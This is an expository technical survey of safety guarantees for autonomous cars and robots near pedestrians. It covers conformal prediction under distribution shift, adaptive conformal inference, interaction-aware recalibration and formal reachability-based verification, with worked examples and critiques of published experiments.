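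When the car never revised its initial plan, the planner with fixed calibration data often broke the safety constraint. Synthetic data without an allowance also led to violations. Both planners with an allowance reached the coverage target and near-perfect safety in all ten environments.

When the car replanned at every step, collisions became rarer even where the regions' coverage had deteriorated. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, in which the car detects where the obstacle has gone and corrects its path. They observed collisions only when an obstacle was far outside its region. A low collision rate in closed-loop tests is therefore poor evidence that a coverage guarantee still holds after a shift, because replanning may be preventing collisions that the regions alone would not. At a busier crossing or a higher speed, the car may not have time to correct its path.

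The whole theorem depends on r, which Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know without prior knowledge. They propose two ways to estimate it. The first compares synthetic errors with those from a few real trajectories recorded in the new condition. The second calculates a bound from how well the diffusion model predicts the noise in held-out data from that condition. If no such data exist, they pool data from the most similar conditions they have. For dense fog, they might combine data from light fog and drizzle, which works only if people in dense fog behave much as they do in those conditions.

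These estimates can be too low. A few trajectories will rarely include a one-in-a-hundred surprise, and the theorem does not allow for an error in r. The second method has a further problem because its bound limits the root-mean-square distance between the distributions, while the experiments enlarge the radius according to the largest change in any error. If 1 per cent of errors grow by 10 m and the rest stay the same, the root-mean-square distance is 1 m and the largest change is 10 m, so a bound on the distance does not by itself limit the largest change.

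The nuisance parameter may also leave out relevant conditions. If a street outside a school has the same traffic density as a street elsewhere, the software would generate the same errors for both.

Speed is another limitation. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stayed below 500 milliseconds with 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples. Rahaman and colleagues consider that fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated car's time step was 125 milliseconds.

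### Updating the region while driving

Adaptive conformal inference needs neither a likelihood ratio nor a shift budget. It adjusts the confidence level after every step, according to whether the last region contained the pedestrian. Let αₜ be the miss rate for which the software sets the region at step t, and let eₜ be 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

where γ is the learning rate. A miss lowers α and enlarges the next region. A success raises α slightly and shrinks it.

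Suppose δ and the initial α are both 0.05 and the software has 999 stored errors. With γ = 0.05, a single miss lowers α to 0.0025, and the radius changes from the 950th smallest error to the 998th. A second miss in a row makes α negative, and the region is infinite for the next 19 steps. With γ = 0.005, it takes 11 misses in a row to make α negative.

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, base their planner on a bound by Gibbs and Candès for the share of misses over T steps:

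| (e₁ + … + e_T)/T − δ | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (γT)

The proof adds up the updates. Over T steps, α changes by γ times the difference between the permitted number of misses, Tδ, and the actual number. But α always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When α is below 0, the region is infinite and cannot miss, so α rises. When α is above 1, the region is empty and always misses, so α falls. Because α stays within these bounds, the number of misses cannot be far from Tδ.

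No part of this argument uses a probability distribution, so the bound holds for any sequence of pedestrians, even if their behaviour changes at every step. The bound covers both too many and too few misses. For safety only the upper side matters, and Dixit and colleagues use the tighter one-sided limit (α₁ + γ)/(γT). For δ = α₁ = 0.05:

| Steps T | Learning rate γ | Largest deviation from 5% (two-sided bound) | Highest possible miss rate (one-sided bound) |
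|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 2.0 points | 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 19.1 points | 6.1% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 100 points | 15% |
| 20 | 0.005 | no useful limit | 60% |

At two steps a second, 1,000 steps are a little over eight minutes of driving, and a ten-second crossing is 20 steps. Over one crossing, the guarantee allows misses at 3 of the 20 steps with the higher learning rate and 12 with the lower one. A high learning rate gives a tighter bound but makes the size of the region change abruptly.

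A good long-run average is also weak evidence that the individual regions are good. A program could ignore the pedestrians and still miss exactly 5 per cent of the time by outputting an empty region at every twentieth step and an infinite one at the other 19. Adaptive conformal inference behaves in almost the same way if every new error is larger than all the stored ones. Every finite region then misses, but the method outputs enough infinite regions to keep the average miss rate at 5 per cent. This phase is normally temporary because the software adds the new errors to its store.

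Rahaman and colleagues also object that the guarantees of planners based on the adaptive method hold on average over time but not at each moment.

The software also has to wait two seconds to check a two-second forecast. If a pedestrian suddenly starts to run, the region for that horizon does not grow until two seconds later, which is longer than the example car needs to stop.

### Adaptive regions in a planner

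Dixit and colleagues put these regions into a model predictive controller. The software calibrates on forecast errors from the current episode, so it needs no recordings from earlier ones. They prove that if the optimisation always has a solution, the probability of keeping a safe distance, averaged over the steps, is at least 1 − δ minus the one-sided term.

That condition conflicts with the error bound, which relies on infinite regions after a series of misses, because no plan can avoid an infinite region. Dixit and colleagues therefore cap the radius at the largest error physically possible, given how hard the obstacle can accelerate. If the cap is correct, a capped region always contains the obstacle, so the bound still holds. For a pedestrian, this amounts to planning around every position the person could reach, as a worst-case planner does, and such a plan may still not exist.

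They tested the planner on a simulated drone that had to dodge a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each value of δ. At δ = 0.05, the optimisation was feasible in 80.9 per cent of runs, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those. At δ = 0.025, it was feasible in 83.8 per cent of runs, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2 per cent of those. A comparison planner that assumed Gaussian errors was feasible in about 97 per cent of runs and avoided the frisbee every time.

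At δ = 0.05, the adaptive planner's minimum distance from the frisbee averaged 2.7, compared with 4.3 for the Gaussian planner. Dixit and colleagues count the smaller distance as an advantage because the drone makes smaller detours. But the Gaussian planner had the better safety record here, and the adaptive planner had no plan in nearly a fifth of the runs. Dixit and colleagues attribute the missing plans to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the learning rate is too high.

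*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng et al., 2024) later applied adaptive regions to pedestrians. Its method uses the regions to block unsafe actions while a robot plans with incomplete information. Sheng and colleagues tested it on recorded pedestrian tracks with up to hundreds of people.

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a robot's neural network the size of the adaptive regions as an extra input and penalised the robot during training for entering those regions. They tested the robot in simulated crowds of 20 people, under the training conditions and under three shifts. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

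| Condition | Regions as input and penalty | Regions as input only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2.9% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| A fifth of people move at up to 2 m/s | 12.8% | 23.0% | 25.8% |
| Different model of pedestrian behaviour | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| People walk in groups | 5.7% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

The complete method had the fewest collisions of the three in every condition, but with faster people its collision rate was more than four times as high as under the training conditions. Giving the network only the forecasts' uncertainty made little difference with faster people, and most of the improvement came with the penalty. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the performance loss under a shift but does not eliminate it. The coverage guarantee applies only to the regions, because a penalty during training does not prevent the robot from entering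 them later.

In the experiments in *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), ordinary adaptive regions repeatedly became infinite when the pedestrians' behaviour shifted, and a planner that used them as hard constraints reached its goal in only 20 per cent of runs. With the paper's own update rule, the robot reached its goal every time and took half as long, but its collision rate was 20 per cent compared with 10. Each method had ten runs per scenario in the main comparison, so the difference is a single collision. Even ten runs without a collision would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent.

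Their update rule also limits the long-run miss rate by making the region infinite once the accumulated excess of misses passes a threshold. The threshold rises over time and is proportional to a constant that the engineers choose. If the constant is 1, the upper bound on the miss rate is 23 percentage points above the target after 1,000 steps and 11 points above it after a million. A smaller constant tightens the bound but makes the regions infinite sooner.

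Guo and colleagues do not assume that the robot always has a safe plan. Their planner first looks for an efficient route, treating the regions as penalties. A separate check then certifies the route if it stays far enough from every region. If it doesn't, the software checks a set of slower and braking manoeuvres, and if none of them passes, the robot brakes without a certificate. The resulting bound is

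share of steps with a violation ≤ δ + r_T + share of steps with an untracked pedestrian or no certified action

where r_T is the excess described above. The last term makes the bound more honest than a theorem that simply assumes feasibility, but it also takes back some of what the infinite regions provide. While a region is infinite, no action can pass the check, not even braking, so every such step adds to the last term. If that happens at a fifth of all steps, the bound permits violations at 25 per cent of steps or more, even with a 5 per cent target.

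## Pedestrians who react to the car

An interaction-induced shift is a distribution shift that occurs because pedestrians react to how the car drives. Engineers can cause such a shift when they change a conformal planner's margin, because the margin determines the plan and the plan changes how pedestrians move. Their movement in turn determines how large the margin has to be.

In the example crossing, suppose that the cars in all 999 recordings slowed to walking pace for people at the kerb. The 950th error is 0.8 m and the required distance is 0.5 m, so the car must stay 1.3 m from the forecast position, and the planner lets it pass a pedestrian 1.5 m from its path at 30 km/h. At that speed, some people jump back and others hurry across, and the 950th error grows to 1.1 m. Once the engineers install the new radius, the car has to stay 1.6 m away, so it slows down, people behave as they did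 in the recordings, and the error returns to 0.8 m. If the engineers recalibrate again, the radius shrinks to 0.8 m and the car goes back to passing at 30 km/h.

In this example, no radius matches the errors that result from using it. Any radius up to 1.0 m lets the car pass and is too small, while any larger radius makes the car slow down and is larger than necessary. A safe radius exists, but repeated calibration never converges to it.

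### Which assumption fails

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe a pedestrian's movement by

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ, xₜ, uₜ, νₜ)

where yₜ is the pedestrian's state at step t, xₜ the car's state, uₜ the car's control, and νₜ the pedestrian's intentions and other randomness. The 2023 planner by Lindemann and colleagues assumes that xₜ and uₜ have no effect. If they do affect pedestrians, the recordings come from the distribution for the old way of driving and the new crossing from the distribution for the new one, so the errors are no longer exchangeable.

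Recordings made around human drivers don't solve this, even if the engineers keep only those in which the driver passed at 30 km/h. Drivers choose when to pass at that speed, and may do so because the pedestrian has waved them on or is looking at a phone. A planner that passes whenever the forecast distance is large enough will also pass people those drivers would have slowed down for.

Recordings from the company's own cars are valid for the software version that made them. But calibrating on them gives a new radius, and installing that radius changes the cars' plans, so the recordings are always one version behind. Testing on a random half of the recordings won't reveal this mismatch.

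### Enlarging the radius for the next plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues work in rounds. In each round, the car carries out one fixed plan many times from the same starting situation, and the engineers record the largest forecast error from each run. They then use a high quantile q of these errors to set the radius for the next plan.

The guarantee has two levels. With both set at 5 per cent and 999 runs, its formula selects the 988th smallest error, which is more cautious than the 961st selected by the exact binomial rule.

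The quantile q is valid only for the plan that the car has just driven. To carry it over to the next plan, they assume a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much one quantity can change when another does. Here it limits how far the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, would move differently if the car drove differently:

max over t of ‖yₜ(new plan) − yₜ(old plan)‖ ≤ b · max over t of ‖uₜ(new) − uₜ(old)‖ = M

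If b is 0.1 m per m/s and the new plan never differs from the old one by more than 2 m/s, nobody ends up more than M = 0.2 m from where they would have been. No run's largest forecast error can then grow by more than 0.2 m, so a valid radius for the new plan is

r = q + M

The difficulty is that M depends on the new plan, which depends on r. One solution is to try different values of r, compute the plan for each, and keep the smallest r that is at least q + M. This takes many planning runs. The other solution assumes that the plan itself changes by at most a fixed amount for each metre of radius. Multiplying that amount by b gives a gain κ. If κ = 0.25, changing the radius by 1 m changes the car's plan, and through it the pedestrians' positions, by no more than 25 cm. The smallest valid radius then has a formula:

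r_new = (q + κ · r_old) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r_old

r_new = (q − κ · r_old) / (1 − κ) if q > r_old

Suppose the first plan uses a radius of 2 m, the runs give q = 0.8 m, and κ = 0.25. The new radius is (0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04 m. This is the measured 0.8 m plus an M of 0.25 × (2 − 1.04) = 0.24 m. If the engineers had used 0.8 m as the new radius, the plan would have changed more, and the errors could have grown to 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.1 m.

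In the next round the car drives closer to the pedestrian, who reacts more strongly, and q rises to 0.9 m. The radius still falls, to (0.9 + 0.26)/1.25 = 0.93 m. The car now must stay 1.43 m from the forecast position and may pass at 30 km/h.

The theorem guarantees safety in each round if κ is below 1 and a plan exists for the new radius. When the radius has to grow, a κ of 1 or more means that each extra metre can increase the errors by a metre or more, so no increase is certain to be enough.

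Convergence needs a stricter condition. Let r* be the radius that matches the errors it produces. In the worst case, each round multiplies the distance from r* by 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. For κ = 0.25, the factor is two thirds. Random error in q also affects the final radius, multiplied by up to 1/(1 − 3κ). With κ = 0.25, an error of 5 cm in each round could keep the radius up to 20 cm away from r*.

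If κ is between 1/3 and 1, the guarantee still holds in every round, but the theorem doesn't show that the radius settles. The guarantee also applies to each round separately. If each calibration set has a 5 per cent chance of giving too little coverage, the union bound gives no useful limit on the chance that this happens at least once in 20 rounds.

### The simulated pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian in five-second runs of 50 steps. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s, and the car's presence adds a velocity of up to 1 m/s away from the car, which shrinks with distance. They deliberately left this reaction out of the predictor. The car has to stay at least 0.8 m from the pedestrian, the target probability is 90 per cent, and each round has 1,000 runs.

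They compared both versions of their method with three simpler rules:

| Rule | New calibration each round | Adds M | Final radius | Share of runs with the pedestrian inside the region throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions of the new method | yes | yes | about 0.78 m | at the target |
| Recalibration only | yes | no | not stated | near zero in early rounds, later recovers |
| One calibration, with M | no | yes | about 0.54 m | near zero |
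| One calibration without a reacting pedestrian | no | no | about 0.54 m | near zero |

Using a radius of 0.54 m instead of 0.78 m reduced coverage from about 90 per cent to almost nothing. This is possible because the push affects every run similarly. If it adds 20 or 30 cm to nearly every error, nearly every pedestrian ends up outside the region.

In this simulation, the pedestrian always moves away from the car, so most of the misses are probably harmless. Real pedestrians sometimes cross in front of a car because it is still some distance away. The experiment shows that reactions can destroy coverage, but it doesn't test the most dangerous reactions.

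### Several agents and barrier functions

A second experiment put one simulated quadcopter among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m in the first update and later to about 1 m. The gain κ was 0.6, above the limit of 1/3 for guaranteed convergence. The radius probably settled anyway because, while it is shrinking, the factor per round is only 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 here.

No rule led to a collision in these tests, including the rules without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions in training, so a change in one aircraft's plan hardly affected them.

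Their guarantee for five agents at once is also weaker than they claim. They calculate a 90 per cent quantile for each agent, use the largest of the five as everyone's radius, and write that safety therefore holds for all agents simultaneously. But each agent may still leave its region in 10 per cent of runs, and if these failures occur in different runs, at least one agent leaves its region in half of all runs. Calculating the quantile from the largest error among the agents in each run would give the intended guarantee.

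*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same update to control barrier functions. A barrier function assigns each state a number that is zero or more when the state is safe, and the controller may choose only controls that keep this number from falling too fast. If its model of the car is inaccurate, the controller needs a margin for the model error. The margin changes the controls and therefore the states the car reaches, where the model error may be different. The circularity is the same, but it comes from the car instead of a pedestrian.

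A calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. In one example, a quantity x has to stay at or above zero, but the model reverses the effect of the control, so a control that raises x in the model lowers it in reality. The old controller always applies −0.3, which in reality raises x, and every run is safe. Calibration on these runs gives a margin of about 1.34. The new controller applies a positive control to satisfy this larger margin in the model, and x falls below zero in every run.

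The 2025 method assumes that the first plan is safe, while the 2026 method does not require a safe first controller. This difference affects only the first round, because the 2025 proof for later rounds uses only the errors measured in the round before. Without a safe first plan, both methods' guarantees start in the second round and do not cover the people in the first.

### Repeating the calibration until it settles

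Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternate between driving and recalibrating, but they smooth the updates instead of adding M. The new radius is, for instance, 90 per cent of the newly calibrated value plus 10 per cent of the old radius. Their guarantee applies only at a fixed point, where the radius and the errors match. They prove that the process reaches a fixed point if a change in the radius always leads to a smaller change in the radius required next. That condition fails in the example crossing, where the radius alternates between 0.8 and 1.1 m.

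The method was tested on simulated vehicles that avoid one another. The target was for at most 15 per cent of positions to fall outside the regions in tests with two vehicles, and at most 10 per cent in tests with three.

| Method | Two vehicles: positions missed | Two vehicles: runs with a collision | Three vehicles: positions missed | Three vehicles: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
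| One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 40.4% | 2.3% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 0% |

Calibrating the safety margin only once made it far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three. Engineers therefore can't assume that the old margin becomes safer when pedestrians react to a more careful car. Repeated calibration came much closer to the target in both cases.

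With three vehicles, however, the process met its stopping rule after four rounds but had not settled. When Binny and Dixit continued it without retraining the predictor, the regions began to change again, and they conclude that the fixed point was unstable. The guarantee then holds only for the radius at that point, and small disturbances move the system away from it.

The process also starts with a radius of zero. In the two-vehicle tests, the planner with no margin collided in 43 per cent of runs. That collision rate is acceptable in a simulator, but nobody could collect the first calibration set that way among real pedestrians.

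### Simulating the reactions to each plan

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) runs the repetition in the robot's software. The robot first makes a plan with no margin, and a crowd simulator generates people's reactions to it. The software uses the resulting forecast errors to calibrate a margin, and the planner makes a new plan with that margin. The software repeats this up to ten times before the robot moves, so real people never encounter the intermediate plans.

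The guarantee again requires the process to converge, and also requires the simulated people to react as real ones do. In the experiments, the same program, ORCA, controlled both the simulated reactions and the people in the test. Huang and colleagues say this is probably why one repetition worked about as well as ten, and they expect to need more repetitions with real people.

The theorem guarantees that the robot keeps its distance from everyone with probability at least 1 − αNT, where N is the number of people, T is the number of steps and α is the failure probability for each person at each step. With the paper's settings of α = 0.05, ten people and five steps, this bound is −1.5, so it guarantees nothing about the whole crowd. A 95 per cent guarantee for the same number of people and steps would need α = 0.001.

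In 100 test runs with ten people, the new method's regions contained a person's position at all five steps 93 per cent of the time. Fixed regions, calibrated once on a crowd without the robot, did so 85 per cent of the time. Both rates exceeded the 75 per cent that the theory requires for one person. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 runs with the new method and 99 with the fixed regions. The simulated reactions thus improved coverage but made no visible difference to collisions.

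The forecasts covered 1.25 seconds, and the robot's top speed was 1 m/s. The example car needs 1.34 seconds just to stop, so it would need longer forecasts. People would then have more time to react in ways the simulator doesn't reproduce.

### Detecting a reaction while driving

*Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024), a master's thesis at TU Delft, describes software that compares earlier forecasts with what each road user then did, instead of trying to predict their reactions to the car. If the error exceeds a calibrated threshold, the software treats that road user as an outlier and enlarges the region around them. The others keep their ordinary regions, so the car isn't overcautious towards everyone.

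The size of the new region depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With 999 recordings and a 95 per cent target, a divergence of 0.04 moves the radius from the 950th smallest error to about the 990th. If the divergence is above roughly 0.15, no finite radius meets the target.

The software has only a few observations of the road user in front of it, too few to estimate a distribution. Prashar therefore assumes that errors grow as the road user gets closer to the car, according to a formula with one parameter for the strength of the effect and one for its range. The software uses this formula to enlarge the calibration errors, then measures how far the enlarged errors diverge from the original ones. If the formula understates how much people react, the estimated divergence is too small and the guarantee fails. Prashar tested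 the method among simulated vehicles, and the right parameters may be quite different for pedestrians.

As with adaptive conformal inference, the region grows only after a forecast has failed, which may be too late.

### What engineers could check on a public road

The method by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gives the strongest guarantee of these approaches because the guarantee holds before the process has converged. The guarantee depends on a known limit to people's reactions, an initial plan that is already safe, and many runs of the same situation.

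The limit b compares the same person, with the same intentions, under two different plans. It can be measured directly in a simulator, which can replay a pedestrian with the same random numbers, but not on a street, where nobody crosses twice under identical conditions. Calculating b from a model doesn't help much either, because the formula multiplies small effects over many steps. For the simulated pedestrian, with the car never closer than 0.8 m, it gives a b of about 190 m per m/s. A change of 0.1 m/s in the car's velocity could then move the pedestrian by 19 m, although the push in this simulation can't produce a difference of more than 10 m in five seconds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is too conservative for all but short horizons and suggest estimating the limit from data, which somewhat lowers the confidence level of the guarantee.

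There may be no finite limit on how far a pedestrian's position shifts relative to a change in the car's speed. Someone deciding whether to cross may go if the car is doing 29 km/h and wait if it is doing 30. After two seconds at a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, the person's position differs by 3 m between the two cases, however small the difference in the car's speed. Few people will be this close to changing their decision, so a limit on the share who change it would be more realistic than a limit on how far each person's position shifts.

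The planner's output can also change abruptly. Suppose a parked van leaves the example car no room to steer, so it must wait if the radius is above 1.0 m and may pass at 30 km/h if the radius is smaller. The step from 1.04 to 0.93 m in the worked update then changes its speed from zero to 8.33 m/s, and the closed-form rule no longer applies. The slower search for r still works. With b = 0.1 m per m/s, passing would need a radius of 0.9 + 0.83 = 1.73 m, so the car keeps waiting. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' proof that plans change smoothly covers only convex problems. That excludes problems where the car can go around an obstacle on either side, as it must in their own simulation.

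Engineers could test a weaker condition with an experiment. At each crossing, the software would choose at random between the old plan and a slightly faster one. The two groups of pedestrians would be comparable, so the engineers could see whether the faster plan increases the high quantile of the errors by more than M. The safety proof requires only that it doesn't, even if a few people change their minds. But some pedestrians would have to encounter the faster plan before there was any support for its guarantee, and testing a step from 20 to 22 km/h would provide little evidence about a step to 30.

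A safe first plan is easier to check. If 59 independent crossings pass without a violation, the engineers can claim a success rate of at least 95 per cent at that place with 95 per cent confidence. They can't follow Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' suggestion of choosing a radius large enough to cover every reaction, because a child running at 3 m/s covers 15 m in five seconds, and a car on a city street can't stay that far from everyone.

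Repeating the runs is the hardest condition to meet. Every run has to start with the car and the pedestrian in the same positions, and the car has to carry out its plan for the full five seconds without responding to the pedestrian. Twenty rounds would take 20,000 runs, and the 90 per cent target would permit 100 violations in every thousand. A company could instead pool all crossings at one junction, but its planner would have to react to each situation, which would require a new proof of the theorem.

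Pooled crossings would also take weeks to collect, and people might change their habits meanwhile. The theorem assumes that pedestrians' behaviour depends only on the car's current plan. If residents learn that the new cars always stop, more of them may step out without looking, and they may keep doing so after the next update makes the cars yield less readily.

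## Formal verification of driving near pedestrians

Formal verification depends on how pedestrians are able to move, unlike conformal guarantees, which depend on how they usually move. For a worst-case guarantee, engineers specify a model of the car, a set of movements the pedestrian might make, and an event to rule out, such as a collision while the car is moving. They then prove that no movement in the set leads to that event.

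The proof uses no calibration data, so it doesn't assume exchangeability. Pedestrians may also react to the car in any way, as long as their movements stay within the set the model allows. If someone hurries because a car is coming, the guarantee still holds unless they move faster than the model allows. But a single movement outside the set invalidates the guarantee, and the proof gives no estimate of how often that will happen.

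*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) lists three common formal verification techniques. Model checking comes from software development and compares a program's behaviour with its specification. Theorem proving derives safety from axioms. Reachability analysis calculates where a moving system could go, which makes it a natural choice for driving.

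### Where a pedestrian could be

The reachable set contains every state that a car or a pedestrian could be in at a given time. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define it as

R(t) = { ξ(t, x₀, u) : x₀ in X₀, and u(s) in U for every s from 0 to t }

where X₀ is the set of possible starting states, U is the set of possible inputs (for a pedestrian, accelerations), and ξ is the state that results at time t. If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction at once, the positions in R(t) form a disc with a radius of 2t metres.

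For most models, nobody can calculate this set exactly, so the software calculates a slightly larger set that contains it. A path that avoids the larger set also avoids the exact one. But a path can overlap the larger set without touching the exact one, so the software sometimes rejects a safe plan.

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) call a plan safe if the area the car could occupy never intersects the area that anyone else could occupy. They add that this guarantee holds only for the uncertainties and behaviours included in the model.

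### The example crossing in the worst case

If the pedestrian in the example can immediately move at 2 m/s, she could enter the car's path after 0.75 s, but the car needs 1.34 s and 6.8 m to stop from 30 km/h.

This example assumes that the car is 4.5 m long and treats the pedestrian as a point. If she sets off when the front of the car is at least 9.1 m short of her, the car can stop before she reaches it, even if she walks towards it. If the front is less than about 1.6 m short of her, the whole car gets past in time. Between these distances, neither braking nor driving on at 30 km/h is certain to prevent a collision with a moving car. A car that passes her at 30 km/h has to cross this stretch, so passing at that speed can't be guaranteed to avoid such a collision.

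The car can pass if it is slow enough to stop within 0.75 s from any position. Braking takes effect after 0.3 s and slows the car at 8 m/s², so the highest speed is 8 × (0.75 − 0.3) = 3.6 m/s, or 13 km/h. The guarantee is then passive safety, which means that the car is at rest whenever a collision occurs, though the pedestrian might still walk into it.

The result depends heavily on what the model lets the pedestrian do:

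| Assumed movement | Earliest entry into the path | Highest passing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s at once, such as a running child | 0.5 s | 6 km/h |
| 2 m/s at once | 0.75 s | 13 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s at once | 1.0 s | 20 km/h |
| Acceleration of 2 m/s², up to 2 m/s | 1.25 s | 27 km/h |
| Acceleration of 0.6 m/s², up to 2 m/s | 2.24 s | 56 km/h |
| Stays on the pavement | never | no limit because of her |

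The street, the car and the person are the same in every row, so a "proof of safety" for this crossing can permit almost any urban speed, depending on the assumed movement.

### Limits on acceleration

Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, use the model in the fifth row as their default. They treat the pedestrian as a point with a maximum speed of 2 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 0.6 m/s². Someone who starts at position s₀ with velocity v₀ is then, at time t, within

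½ · 0.6 · t²

metres of s₀ + v₀t. Once the pedestrian could have reached 2 m/s, a second disc, which grows at that speed, also limits the position. The software intersects the two regions and enlarges them to allow for the pedestrian's body and for measurement errors. It calculates the occupied area for whole time intervals instead of single moments, so it leaves no unchecked gap between steps, unlike the conformal planners.

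The speed limit comes from a standard for machine safety and marks the transition from walking to running, so a pedestrian who suddenly runs is outside the default model. The acceleration limit is even more restrictive. Under it, a person standing still would need 2.5 s to reach an ordinary walking speed of 1.5 m/s. Someone walking along the pavement at 1.4 m/s would need 3.7 s to turn through a right angle without changing speed, although real pedestrians can change course within a step.

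Koschi and colleagues report that their predicted regions contained every recorded pedestrian position in two tests. One used 11 pedestrians tracked from a moving vehicle, with predictions of up to two seconds. The other used 389 pedestrians in a street scene in Zurich. Everyone in the vehicle recordings walked, so that test did not cover running.

The Zurich result is also partly circular, because the acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² was based on the same dataset. Even if the 389 people had been an independent sample, finding no failures among them would be compatible with up to 0.77 per cent of pedestrians leaving their regions.

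The allowance for measurement errors may have helped as well. In the vehicle recordings, it ranged from 0.19 to 0.96 m for position and from 0.21 to 1.5 m/s for speed. With the smallest values and a body radius of 0.35 m, the pedestrian in the example could reach the car's path after 1.47 s, and the car is still allowed to pass at 30 km/h. With the largest values, she could reach it after 0.12 s, before the brakes respond, so the car is not allowed to pass at all. Poor tracking can therefore widen the regions enough to hide an acceleration limit that is too low.

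### Assuming that pedestrians obey the rules

Koschi and colleagues also let traffic rules shrink the predicted area. They base these rules on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty. By default, pedestrians stay on the pavement and on crossings where they have priority. The software drops a rule for a pedestrian once that person's movement contradicts it:

- If a pedestrian can no longer stop before the road, the prediction includes stepping into it, but assumes that the person then slows at 0.6 m/s² and stops.
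- If that too becomes impossible, the prediction includes crossing the whole road, by the shortest route and within a corridor 2 m wide.
- If a pedestrian is already on the road, the prediction includes a strip 1 m wide along its edge.
- If a pedestrian enters a crossing without priority, the prediction includes all crossings.

CommonRoad's software tool *SPOT* predicts the area each road user could occupy. When someone breaks a rule, SPOT removes the corresponding assumption for that person only, so the area predicted for everyone else does not grow. It also raises the speed and acceleration limits when it measures a higher value.

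In the example, the predicted area for a pedestrian standing on the pavement ends at the kerb. If the kerb is outside the car's path, the car may pass at 30 km/h.

Suppose she steps out anyway, at 2 m/s, when the car is 6 m away. Even if the software drops the rules the instant she moves, the car takes 0.3 s to react. It reaches her crossing point 0.88 s after she steps out, still moving at about 13 km/h, and she is already 27 cm inside its path. The larger prediction is correct but comes too late to prevent the collision.

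Software also needs time to recognize that a pedestrian will cross the road. In one recorded case, a pedestrian stepped onto the road at 1.4 m/s, and the software predicted that he would stop before reaching the other side. Half a second later, after he took another step, it predicted that he would cross completely. A car at 30 km/h travels 4.2 m in that half-second.

This guarantee is about fault. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, calls it legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else behaves legally. If the car hits someone, the company can show that the other person broke a rule. Zhao and colleagues likewise expect formal proofs to make liability easier to decide. Such proofs may matter to a court or an insurer, but they do not protect a child who runs after a ball. Koschi and colleagues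 recognise this problem and suggest that the car should stop assuming in advance that a child playing beside the road will follow the rules. The car would then have to recognise the child and slow down.

### Always holding a fail-safe manoeuvre

A company can't verify every possible traffic situation before a car leaves the factory. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff therefore propose that the car verify each planned trajectory while driving.

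Pek and Althoff describe the procedure in detail in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory, usually based on what other people will most likely do. The verification software then predicts every position those people could legally reach. It finds the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which the car could still avoid a collision, wherever they legally move. It then plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts at that moment, such as braking to a stop or swerving into a free lane.

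If the software finds such a manoeuvre, the car may start on the proposed trajectory. Before the last safe moment, the software tries to verify a new plan. If it succeeds, the car continues; otherwise, the car carries out the earlier fail-safe manoeuvre.

The proof is by induction. The car starts at rest, which is safe. At every later step, it either follows a new verified plan or continues with the old one, which ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. So if the car is safe at one step, it is also safe at the next.

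This avoids the feasibility problem of conformal MPC, in which a new forecast can leave the car without a plan. Here, the old prediction already covered everything a pedestrian was allowed to do, so the old manoeuvre remains safe whatever the new forecast is. The drawback is that the car has to slow down earlier, before it loses its last safe option.

The induction fails if the software has to enlarge its model of how pedestrians move. If the car has verified a manoeuvre for pedestrians with a top speed of 2 m/s and then measures one at 2.5 m/s, its new prediction covers positions that the old one excluded. The old manoeuvre may no longer be safe, and there may be no safe alternative. The theorem's guarantee over an infinite time horizon therefore holds only while everyone keeps to the assumptions.

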